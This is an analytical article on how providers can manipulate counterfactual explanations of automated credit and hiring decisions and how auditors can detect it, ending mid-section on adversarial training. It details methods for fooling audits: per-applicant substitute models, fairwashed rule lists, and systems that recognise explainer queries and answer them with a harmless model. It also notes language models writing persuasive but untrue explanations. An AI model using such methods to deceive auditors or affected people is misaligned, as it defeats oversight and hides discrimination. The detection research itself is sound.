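# Manipulating the counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, and detecting it

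## Counterfactual explanations and the three claims they make

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to a person's data that would have changed an automated decision. For example, a bank's scoring system refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that €2,000 more income would have led to approval. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the system works. But the explanation may be false, or true but misleading, and the applicant usually has no way to find out.

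The provider is the organisation that runs the decision system and issues the explanations. The recipient is the person who gets a decision with its explanation. An auditor is an outside party that checks the system or its explanations. Some auditors can inspect the model, the data and the code, while others have black-box access, which means they can only submit cases and see the outputs.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the form that later work built on. In their template, the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other, stated values while everything else stayed constant. This form appealed to Wachter and colleagues because it does not describe the inside of the model. A network with millions of internal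 variables is very hard to explain to a layperson, but the effect of income on its output fits in a sentence. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change what they do next. Later writers call that last use recourse, meaning changes a person can make to obtain a different decision. The cost of recourse is the size of those changes.

### Searching for the nearest approved case

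Training a model and explaining one of its decisions are closely related computations. In training, the computer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual explanation it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the case. Starting from a refused applicant's data x, it looks for an altered case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

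Here f(x′) is the model's approval probability for the altered case, so the first term shrinks towards zero as approval becomes certain. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. The number λ sets how much weight a missed approval gets relative to distance. If λ is small, leaving the applicant unchanged minimises the total, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. The target can be a value other than 1. For a model of diabetes risk, they asked what would give a score of 0.5, and one answer was a serum insulin level of 154.3, which would have given a score of 0.51.

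Most of the judgement goes into d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes feature by feature, each divided by how much people in the data typically differ on that feature:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median of the gaps between each person's value and the median value. Suppose five applicants earn 20, 25, 27, 35 and 60 thousand euros. The median is 27, the gaps are 7, 2, 0, 8 and 33, and the median gap is 7. A raise of €2,000 therefore counts as a change of 2/7, or about 0.29. If the top earner made €600,000 instead of €60,000, the median gap would still be 7, but the standard deviation would rise sharply. When most applicants share the same value for a yes-or-no feature, the median gap is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so whoever builds the search has to decide by hand how much a change in that feature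 counts.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters in an experiment with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to differ for a student to get an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search proposed fractional and even negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. Once they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With a distance weighted by median absolute deviation, the search left grade averages unchanged and changed only the exam score, except for the two Black students, whose race it also changed. Those two explanations showed that the model depended on race, which Wachter and colleagues had expected because models trained on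 these data tend to show bias against Black people.

Researchers judge counterfactual explanations by several measures. Validity is whether the change named in an explanation flips the system's decision. Proximity is how small the change is, sparsity is how few features it involves, and plausibility is how realistic the resulting case is. A search that treats features as independent can produce very implausible advice, such as that a patient should gain weight and lower their body mass index. The measures also conflict, since slight changes to five features may score better on proximity than a large change to one, but worse on sparsity.

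A decision usually has many valid counterfactuals. A model approves a whole region of possible cases, and a refused applicant can reach that region through different changes. The search for a counterfactual can also stop in different places depending on where it starts, which Wachter and colleagues consider useful because it yields varied suggestions. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) write in *Explanation Hacking* that for a complex model, there could be thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision.

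The choice of software widens the range further. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) shows this with one refused applicant from a set of Australian credit records. One algorithm changed only the bank-account field. Another changed only the figure for other investments, from 0 to 24. A third changed every field in the record, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. A single algorithm changed four fields when tuned for sparsity and seven when tuned for plausibility. No fact about the model makes one of these explanations the correct one, so somebody has to choose. The paper cites research in which most developers chose by rules of thumb such as personal preference.

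### One refusal, three claims

A hypothetical lender scores applicants by doubling their income in thousands of euros, adding 10 for a permanent contract, and subtracting 8 for membership in group G. It approves scores of 60 or above. Membership in G represents a protected attribute, a feature such as sex on which decisions may not lawfully depend. An applicant in G with an income of €27,000 and a permanent contract scores 54 + 10 − 8 = 56, so the lender refuses the application.

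| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | Refusal |
| €1,000 more income | 58 | Refusal |
| €2,000 more income | 60 | Approval |
| Not in G | 64 | Approval |
| Not in G, and €2,000 less income | 60 | Approval |
| €2,000 more income, but no permanent contract | 50 | Refusal |

If the lender writes that €2,000 more income would have led to approval, the applicant will assume that this change flips the decision, that the outcome is as certain as the wording suggests, and that income is the one that matters among the possible changes. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true.

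Suppose the lender names €1,000 instead. The altered case scores 58, so the explanation is invalid. A consistency attack is tampering that makes explanations disagree with the system's decisions or with one another. An auditor with black-box access can expose this attack by submitting the altered application. The applicant can test the explanation only by earning the extra €1,000 and applying again, perhaps a year later. By then the lender may have changed its rule and can blame the second refusal on the change. Invalid explanations also arise without anyone picking a false number, for instance when the provider computes them from a different model than the one that makes the decisions.

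"€2,000 more guarantees approval" is false in a different way. The change does work, but it brings the score to exactly 60, the minimum for approval. If the lender verifies the new income at €28,900, the score is 59.8 and the application is refused. If the raise comes from a new job without a permanent contract, the score is 50. Thin margins are normal because a search for the smallest sufficient change stops just past the threshold, as it did at 0.51 in the diabetes example. Wachter and colleagues wrote that recipients could "possibly" obtain the decision they want, and only under the current model. Confidence inflation is tampering that makes a decision or a promised outcome look more certain than it is. It can also exaggerate how firm a refusal is. A lender that presents a score of 56 as hopeless, when the applicant missed by four points, gives that applicant a reason not to appeal.

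Suppose the lender writes only that €2,000 more income would have led to approval, with no guarantee. The statement is true, but outside G the same applicant would have needed only €25,000, and already earns more than that. The applicant's income falls short because of the eight points for group membership, and an applicant who knew this might go to a lawyer rather than ask for a raise. An alternative-focused attack is tampering that misrepresents which other outcomes, changes or models were available or considered.

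It is the hardest of these to tell from good practice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant were five to ten years younger, or had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. Age weighed most in the decision, but the applicant can act only on the debt and the income. A provider that wants to help would therefore leave age out, and so would one hiding age discrimination. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim at understanding before recourse. Their example also shows that an omission alone is weak evidence of bad faith. An auditor needs to know how the provider chose the explanation. The provider may have cherry-picked, reporting an explanation that its own criterion did not rank first, or it may have picked a criterion that ranked the harmless explanation first, for example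 by heavily penalizing any change in G.

Sorting attacks by the claim they falsify is a convenience, not an established taxonomy. Goethals and colleagues sort them by the stage at which someone interferes: the training data, the model, the case being explained, or the later generation of the explanation. Sorting by claim is more useful for detection because each claim requires a different kind of evidence. Resubmitting one case can refute a claim of validity, but showing that stated confidence is too high requires a record of many outcomes, and no single test case reveals what a provider left out. One manipulation can falsify more than one claim.

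### Who would falsify an explanation

The provider has the best opportunity to manipulate explanations, because it controls both the explanation software and what goes into the letter. Goethals and colleagues group its possible motives under liability, beliefs and profit. The best-studied case is fairwashing, in which a provider promotes the false impression that its model is fair. A bank that favours one demographic group can cite income in its explanations to everyone else. A manufacturer might similarly choose an explanation that attributes an accident to human error rather than to its own design.

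A provider may manipulate explanations because of its beliefs, when it wants to keep certain people out even though the model would treat them evenly. It can give the applicants it likes small, practical suggestions and tell the others to double their income or change their age. Profit is the most ordinary motive. A recruiter might explain a rejection by the lack of Python on a CV and sell the ad space beside that explanation to a company that teaches Python. A lender can name the change that leads to the interest rate it earns most from. Goethals and colleagues present all of these as scenarios, not documented cases, so they show what providers could gain but not how often such manipulation happens.

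A provider needs little skill to manipulate explanations. It can switch explanation methods, adjust the settings of one method, or, if a method gives varying results, rerun it until a convenient answer appears. DiCE, a widely used tool, lets its operator list the features that explanations may mention. If the operator leaves protected attributes off the list, the explanations will never flag discrimination. The same setting also has a legitimate use, which is to limit advice to things people can change. Goethals and colleagues consider it riskier to switch methods from one recipient to the next, because the explanations may then look different enough to attract attention.

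Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and treat fairwashing as a structural risk of every method that explains a model after training. They argue that no such method can certify that a model reasons fairly. The lender example partly supports this, because the lender could still be penalising G even if every explanation it gives is valid and based on income. But their argument is about certifying whole models. An auditor with the right access can often settle the narrower question of whether a particular explanation is true of a particular decision.

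Outsiders can also interfere, by altering the data a model learns from or the cases it receives. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of the literature up to March 2024, describes an attacker who changes a scan slightly so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, which could lead a radiologist to biopsy the wrong place. In the survey's other main example, the attacker changes the weights of a fraud-detection model so that fraudulent payments pass and the explanations make them look normal. An outsider can thus harm someone who relies on the explanation or hide a wrong decision. Most published attacks assume knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, which developers and malicious insiders are more likely to have than strangers. Pachl and colleagues also found very little work on counterfactual explanations; most studies attacked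 methods that score the importance of each feature.

A model can also produce a false explanation without anyone intending it. If a language model writes the letter, it can produce a fluent sentence about income that is unrelated to what decided the case. This can happen even if the model gains nothing in the ordinary sense, because training that rewards explanations for convincing readers can favour such sentences whether or not they are accurate.

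### Duties to explain

Providers would have less reason to falsify explanations if they could decline to give them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, only a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since defined that phrase more fully in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

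The case began when a woman in Austria could not get a ten-euro mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The data that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, as heise online's *ECJ* reports, so the explanation contradicted the decision. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the woman asked a second court to enforce the ruling. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to tell her. The Court answered that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in those data would have led to a different result.

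That is in effect a counterfactual explanation, although the Court suggests it rather than requiring it. The phrase "actually applied" is hard to reconcile with explanations that disagree with the deciding system. The passage gives no guidance on which variations a provider should disclose, or how many, and that omission is enough to allow an alternative-focused attack. The GDPR's rules were in force in December 2026, when Financiarul's *Valentin Ionescu cere ca un om să explice deciziile de credit* set them out for refused borrowers in Romania. Under those rules, the right to information about how the result came about applies only to decisions that a system takes without human involvement.

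In March 2026 SCHUFA, the largest credit agency in Germany, responded by simplifying its model from about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria with a points system, as Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* describes. Consumers can now recalculate their own scores, so they can check how a given change would affect them. They still cannot see what score a particular lender requires.

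Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second European right. People significantly and adversely affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"), not its developer (the "provider"), must give this explanation. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists credit scoring at point 5(b), as Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* notes.

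It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but just before that date the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, for Annex III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, and the rules that decide this are among those postponed. Dziennik.pl's *Algorytm odmówił pracy, kredytu lub świadczenia?* (2026) links the right to the 2027 date and refers people to the GDPR and credit law in the meantime. Under the omnibus, if a high-risk system was in service before the new date, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A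 bank that keeps its present scoring model could therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it even in 2028.

American credit law has a much older duty, the adverse-action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it need not give a counterfactual. But the official commentary on Regulation B is more explicit about omissions than the European texts are. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The applicant in G lost eight points for group membership and was refused by a margin of four, so a notice that mentioned only income would break that rule.

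## Explaining a decision with a substitute model

A lender that wants every letter to mention income and never group G can do this without editing the letters, by running an ordinary explanation program on a different model from the one that made the decision. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that does this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes.

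In this attack, the provider first decides the case with its real model, which uses a protected attribute. It then builds a substitute model that uses only permitted features and reaches the same decision on this one case. Finally, it explains the substitute and sends that explanation with the real decision. It builds a new substitute for each applicant. A recipient can check that the explanation concerns their own data and fits the decision they received, and the explanation passes both checks. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately assume a provider that appears cooperative and always gives a complete explanation; looser rules would make the deception easier.

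### Pruning a decision tree

The construction is easiest to follow with a decision tree, a model that asks a series of questions and decides according to the answers. The lender's scoring rule from the previous section fits into a small tree. It asks whether the applicant belongs to G, then whether they have a permanent contract, and then compares their income with a minimum:

| Minimum income for approval | Permanent contract | No permanent contract |
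|---|---|---|
| In G | €29,000 | €34,000 |
| Not in G | €25,000 | €30,000 |

When an applicant from G asks for an explanation, the lender deletes the question about G and keeps the branch the applicant took. The remaining tree is the top row of the table. Like the real model, it refuses someone with an income of €27,000 and a permanent contract, and the explanation program reports that €2,000 more income would have led to approval. For an applicant outside G, the same procedure leaves the bottom row.

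The explanation is also valid. The pruned tree is the real tree with group membership fixed at this applicant's value, so any change it suggests to a permitted feature would also change the real system's decision. For a single recipient, this is an alternative-focused attack. It becomes a consistency attack only when someone compares letters and sees that the lender told one person with a permanent contract that the minimum is €29,000 and another that it is €25,000.

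A carelessly built substitute is easier to detect. The rule "approve anyone who earns at least €28,000" also refuses this applicant, but it produces the invalid advice to earn €1,000 more. Le Merrer and Trédan's published pseudocode has a similar flaw. At each permitted question, it replaces the branch the applicant did not take with the opposite of the applicant's decision. In the lender's tree, everyone without a permanent contract would then be approved, and the program might advise the applicant to give up their contract. The accompanying proof assumes the fuller tree, which keeps those branches intact.

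### Why one explanation cannot expose the attack

A recipient with only one decision and one explanation cannot tell whether the provider used a lawful model, because some lawful model could always have produced that decision. For example, a model might refuse this exact combination of permitted features and approve every other. Such a model would be odd for a bank, but it uses no protected attribute. An honest provider with a lawful model and a dishonest provider with a substitute can therefore send identical letters.

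Substitutes are also plentiful. Every possible model that uses only permitted features can be paired with an opposite that reverses all its decisions. Exactly one model in each pair refuses the applicant, so Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that a provider picking permitted models at random would find a substitute half the time. Most of those models would be nonsense, and nobody would believe an explanation based on them. The provider's difficulty is finding a plausible substitute, which it can do by pruning if its original model is a decision tree.

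A counterfactual explanation gives the auditor slightly more to check, because it also covers a second case. If the auditor submits that case, a successful substitute has to match both results, and only a quarter of permitted models do. Each further case with a new combination of permitted features halves the number of matching models again, but never reduces it to zero. To rule out every permitted model, the auditor needs two cases with the same permitted features but opposite decisions.

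### Incoherent pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. One example is the applicant in G with €27,000 and a permanent contract, paired with an otherwise identical applicant outside G whom the lender approves. Incoherent pairs exist exactly when the deciding model uses a forbidden feature.

If the model ignores forbidden features, two applicants who match on every permitted feature get the same decision, so no incoherent pair can exist. An auditor who finds one has therefore proved that the model uses a forbidden feature.

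Now suppose that no incoherent pair exists. A second model that changes everyone's group membership to "not in G" and then applies the first model cannot depend on group membership. This change leaves an applicant's permitted features the same, so if it altered the decision, the two versions of the application would form an incoherent pair. Since no such pair exists, the two models agree on everyone, and the first model does not depend on G either. A model that does depend on G must therefore produce at least one incoherent pair.

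An incoherent pair proves discrimination, but it exposes a false explanation only when the provider has denied or omitted the feature. A provider that openly admitted using G would also produce incoherent pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore go slightly too far in describing such a pair as proof of the attack.

The test also depends on the list of permitted features. If postcode is permitted and the model uses it as a stand-in for G, no incoherent pair will appear. The auditor also has to know every feature the system uses, since two applicants who seem identical may differ in one the auditor cannot see. Le Merrer and Trédan mention a count of up to 893 features in Facebook's ad placement.

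### How many pairs an auditor has to try

An auditor who tried every possible case would eventually find an incoherent pair, but real systems accept too many combinations for that. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore measured how often such pairs turn up in ordinary testing. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 bank clients by 24 features and label each a good or bad risk. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex/status, age, and whether the client was a foreigner.

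For each network, they set aside 50 clients and gave each client the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn, producing 2,450 altered cases. Whenever the network's decision changed, the original and the altered case formed an incoherent pair.

| Features swapped | Decision changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence | Pairs needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
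| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper describes the numbers in the last column, from 160 to 2,555, as the requirement for 99% confidence, meaning less than a 1% chance of clearing a model that discriminates. They are too high for that. If 4.25% of pairs are incoherent and each test is independent, the chance of finding none in 107 pairs is 0.9575 to the power of 107, or just under 1%. With 160 pairs, it is just under 0.1%. All five published counts match a 0.1% chance, so they were probably calculated for 99.9% confidence. The paper also swaps the counts for employment and age, giving 490 for employment and 368 for age when the rates it reports imply the reverse.

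The auditor's job is therefore about a third smaller than the paper suggests for an average network, but the networks varied a lot. The standard deviation for swapping all four features was 3.13 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Le Merrer published the code for the experiment in *bouncer problem* with the output of one example run, in which only 2.6% of swaps changed the decision. At that rate an auditor would need 174 pairs for 99% confidence. A provider can also limit the number of queries it accepts from one source, or block a user who sends many near-identical applications.

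Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants outside a group and 40% of otherwise identical applicants inside it, and would still approve everyone in the 40% if they were outside the group. Changing group membership then flips 10% of decisions, and 44 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. The group's approval rate is 80% of the other group's, which is the benchmark the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates for detecting disparate impact. Discrimination is hardest to find with this method when a model discriminates rarely, or only among applicants close to the threshold.

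Comparing explanations can take fewer pairs of applicants than comparing decisions. Popoola and Sheppard propose, as a general condition of fairness, that people who match on all relevant features should receive the same distribution of explanations regardless of their protected group. Consider two applicants with permanent contracts and incomes of €20,000, one in G and one not. The lender refuses both, so they are not an incoherent pair. But the lender uses the pruned trees to tell the first to earn €9,000 more and the second €5,000 more, so anyone who sees both letters knows that something other than income and contract matters. The lender could prevent this by telling both to earn €9,000 more, which would be valid for both but nearly twice the change the second applicant needs.

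### What Facebook told its users

Facebook's explanations of its advertising give some idea of how this works outside the laboratory. Users can click "Why am I seeing this?" on an advertisement to see an explanation of why the advertiser chose them. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested these explanations by placing advertisements themselves, so they knew the targeting criteria. They asked 35 people to install a browser extension, which collected 26,173 advertisements with their explanations. Of the researchers' 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of these people.

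An explanation showed at most one criterion, no matter how many the researchers had combined. The choice depended on the criterion's type and on how many users shared it, with preference given to the most common attribute. An advertiser who targets people by a sensitive trait can therefore add a second criterion that nearly everyone meets, and users will see only the harmless one. Some explanations also mentioned criteria that the advertiser "may" have set, although the researchers had not set them.

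In effect, Facebook explained a rule with several conditions by giving a simpler rule with one. Andreou and colleagues did not show that Facebook meant to deceive anyone, and they accept that a full list might overwhelm a user who is just curious. Their volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives, but this matters less than it would in a survey, because a single campaign is enough to show that explanations can be incomplete. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since moved towards targeting by its own AI models, so explanations of the advertiser's criteria alone would now leave out more of the reasons why someone sees an advertisement.

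### One substitute for a whole population

A provider that builds a new substitute for each person risks contradicting itself when recipients compare notes. If a group of them complains together, it needs a single explanation that covers them all. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program called LaundryML to find one. The explanation takes the form of a rule list, a short sequence of if-then rules that anyone can read. LaundryML looks for rule lists that make this sum small:

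(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the real model give different results. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable results, and K is the number of rules. The provider chooses β, between 0 and 1, and λ, which sets the penalty for longer lists. Raising β produces rule lists that look fairer but match the real decisions less often. In the experiments, the program produced 50 candidates for each setting, and a provider could pick the most convenient one.

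Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Among the people complaining, the model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best rule list agreed with the model for 90.8% of these people and showed a gap of 5.8 points. An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence put sex second for the real model and last for the rule list. The results were weaker for a model that predicted reoffending from Florida criminal records. The gap fell from 17 points to 8, but the rule list agreed with only 74.8% of the model's decisions.

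LaundryML can also answer individual complaints, using a rule list fitted only to people similar to the complainant. It was tested on 2,634 women in the census data. Each had received the unfavourable prediction, and among people similar to her, the model treated men and women differently. At the highest β, LaundryML found a rule list for every woman that gave her the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women.

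Unlike the individual substitutes, a rule list that covers many people gets some decisions wrong. In the census example, it contradicted the real outcome for more than 9% of the complainants. Le Merrer and Trédan regard any such contradiction as direct proof of manipulation, which is right if the provider presents the rule list as the rule it actually applied. A sensible provider will call it a simplification, and honest simplifications make mistakes too. In preliminary tests, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed another possible sign of manipulation, which is that the rule lists fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were made for. An explanation may therefore become less convincing as more people join the complaint.

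### Comparing the substitute's errors across groups

In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues look at where the errors fall instead of how many there are. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants outside G and 40 of 100 in G. One provider explains these decisions with an honest simplification and another with a fairwashed one. Both explanations agree with 90% of the lender's decisions.

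| | Real decisions | Honest simplification | Fairwashed simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals outside G | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Approvals in G | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Approvals turned into refusals, outside G | – | 6 | 10 |
| Approvals turned into refusals, in G | – | 4 | 0 |
| Refusals turned into approvals, outside G | – | 4 | 0 |
| Refusals turned into approvals, in G | – | 6 | 10 |

The honest simplification reverses a tenth of the approvals and a tenth of the refusals in each group. The fairwashed simplification has to turn approvals into refusals outside G and refusals into approvals inside G to close the gap. This is visible in the error rates for each group but not in overall accuracy.

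Shamsabadi and colleagues turned the idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, it calculates how often the substitute confirms or reverses the real model's approvals and refusals. It then compares the groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the result exceeds a threshold, the test raises an alarm. The auditor needs the complainants' data and decisions and must be able to query the substitute, but not the real model.

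The threshold cannot be zero, because even the honest simplification in the example reduced the gap from 20 points to 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some reduction is unavoidable when an imperfect simplification of an unfair model makes errors at the same rate in both groups. The gap shrinks by its original size multiplied by the sum of the two error rates, here 20 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 4 points. An auditor therefore cannot infer bad faith just from an explanation that looks fairer than the decisions.

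In experiments with three datasets and four types of deciding model, the divergence rose as the researchers hid more of the gap. For one model trained on the Florida records, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence. They then considered a provider that knows about the test and keeps its substitute just below the threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, such a provider could present a model with a gap of 21.4 points as perfectly fair without being flagged. At 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues call the test robust, but even at the lower threshold this provider could hide half of the discrimination.

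Lowering the threshold further would catch more cheating but also accuse more honest providers. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which explanations matched the real model better for some groups than for others although nobody had tampered with them. An uneven error pattern is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating. An investigator could fit an ordinary simplified model to the same decisions and measure how uneven its errors are. FRAUD-Detect also covers only yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and one definition of fairness, equal approval rates. A provider that hid discrimination against a smaller subgroup, such as older women, could pass a test that compares all women with all men.

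### Models that recognise an explainer's queries

Besides using the substitute to write explanations, the provider can build it into the decision system. Even an auditor who runs their own explanation software then explains the substitute instead of the real model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this on two popular tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. LIME and SHAP submit many altered copies of a case and fit a simple linear model to the system's outputs. They appeal to auditors because they need no access to the inside of the system.

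The altered copies often look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to tell them apart from real cases and used it to choose between two models. It sends cases that look real to a discriminatory model and those that look like an explainer's queries to a harmless one. LIME and SHAP then mostly explain the harmless model, so the protected attribute disappears from the explanation even though nearly all real people still get discriminatory decisions.

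These experiments concerned importance scores, but searches for counterfactuals and incoherent pairs also submit altered cases. When Le Merrer and Trédan changed one forbidden feature to a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100, 8.09% of the tests gave an incoherent pair, nearly twice the rate they got by swapping all four features between real clients. They warn, however, that a provider may recognise such artificial profiles. Queries made by swapping real values are harder to recognise.

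Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for the switch between models. A system that treats queries differently from people will give some queries an answer that does not fit the answers it gives to similar real cases. Their detector, KNN-CAD, starts from a set of realistic cases that the auditor has collected and submitted. For each new case it finds the nearest of these and separates those that received the same decision from those that received the opposite one. It then calculates a score from the typical distance to each set:

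score = distance to opposite decisions / (distance to same decisions + distance to opposite decisions)

Suppose a query lies at a distance of 1 from similar approved cases and 4 from refused ones. If the system approves it, the score is 4/5, or 0.8, and nothing looks wrong. If the system refuses it, the score is 1/5, or 0.2, because the closest cases were approved. One low score means little, since every system has a boundary where similar people get different decisions. The full test, CAD-Detect, therefore compares the scores of the explainer's queries with those of held-back real cases. If the explainer's queries have many more low scores, the auditor concludes that the system is treating them differently.

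A companion method, CAD-Defend, discards the suspicious queries and generates new ones until it has enough that look normal. On several real datasets, explanations built from these queries revealed the features the provider had tried to hide. In the preprint, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) report that SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered cases are more realistic. Other researchers had already tried to weaken the attack by making explainers generate more realistic queries.

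A positive result from CAD-Detect does not establish a motive. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that a provider might answer unusual queries differently to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying its model. The detector also needs the two models to disagree reasonably often. If the harmless model gives a different answer to only a few queries in a hundred, as with the feature swaps in the German Credit networks, few scores will be low. The detector would probably also work less well on counterfactual searches, because these concentrate on the boundary between approval and refusal, where scores are close to 0.5 even if the provider is honest.

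*SHLIME* (2025) repeated the experiment by Slack and colleagues on the Florida records, then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP against models that recognise the explainers' queries. Some combinations were substantially better at revealing bias than either tool alone. The provider in the original attack had prepared for a known type of query, so the improvement may shrink once providers train their classifiers on the combined queries as well.

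## Shaping the model so that its counterfactuals mislead

A provider can also mislead recipients without a substitute model, by training the deciding model so that an ordinary search for counterfactuals misses the easiest change and reports a harder one. The explanation comes from the real model, and the change it names does flip the decision, so the explanation passes a test of validity. But the recipient wrongly assumes that a much smaller change would not have been enough, which makes this an alternative-focused attack.

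Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that give one group much easier recourse than another but still look fair to an auditor. These models treat an explainer's queries like any others, so a detector such as CAD-Detect has no difference in behaviour to detect.

### Why a search can miss the nearest counterfactual

The search described in the first section minimises λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′). It cannot try every case, so most software uses gradient descent. The program starts from the applicant's data, works out which small change lowers the sum fastest, makes that change, and repeats until no small change helps. The result is a local minimum, a case with a lower sum than everything close to it, though a much better case may exist elsewhere.

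This hardly matters under the lender's points rule, because more income always raises the score. A neural network can respond less consistently to changes in an input. Suppose a lender uses one and refuses an applicant who wants to repay a loan over 36 months. The table shows the network's approval probability for other repayment terms. The last column is the sum that the search tries to reduce, with λ = 10 and a median absolute deviation of 12 months.

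| Term in months | Approval probability | Distance from 36 months | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| 36 | 0.15 | 0 | 7.23 |
| 36.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7.42 |
| 36.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 6.44 |
| 38 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

From 36 months, the sum rises as the term lengthens towards 36.25 months and falls as it shortens towards 30. The search therefore goes down to 24 months and stops, and the lender tells the applicant that a loan one year shorter would have been approved. If the search starts from 36.5 months, it stops at 38. Both answers are valid, but the first requires a change of twelve months and the second a change of two.

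*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes between these two kinds of result, calling a counterfactual strong if it is provably the closest one and weak if a local search merely found it. A weak one guarantees nothing about closer cases. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (2021) points out that gradient-based searches can also fail to find any counterfactual. They can also mislead someone who makes part of the suggested change and then asks again, because the new search may lead to a different local minimum, so that the earlier effort counts for little. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) shows that the total effort can keep growing in this way, possibly without limit.

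All this can happen with an honest provider, but a dishonest one can cause it deliberately. In a small demonstration by Slack and colleagues, two searches from neighbouring points ended in the same place on an ordinarily trained model. After manipulative training, they ended in different places, one much closer to its starting point than the other.

### Training a model to hide cheap recourse

The provider in these experiments wants to favour one group and pass an audit. The auditor runs a standard counterfactual search for refused people in each group and compares how much change the resulting counterfactuals require on average. If the averages differ by less than a set threshold, the model counts as fair. The provider therefore needs the averages to match when the search starts from people's real data. It also needs a secret adjustment, δ, that leads the same search to a counterfactual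 requiring less change. This adjustment is a list of small amounts, one for each feature, that the provider adds to the data of everyone it wants to favour. In one illustration, changing a male applicant's age by half a year was enough.

Training has two stages. The first chooses δ, and adjusts the model's weights along with it, to minimise this sum:

prediction error + average of (f(x + δ) − 1)² + average of d(x, x + δ)

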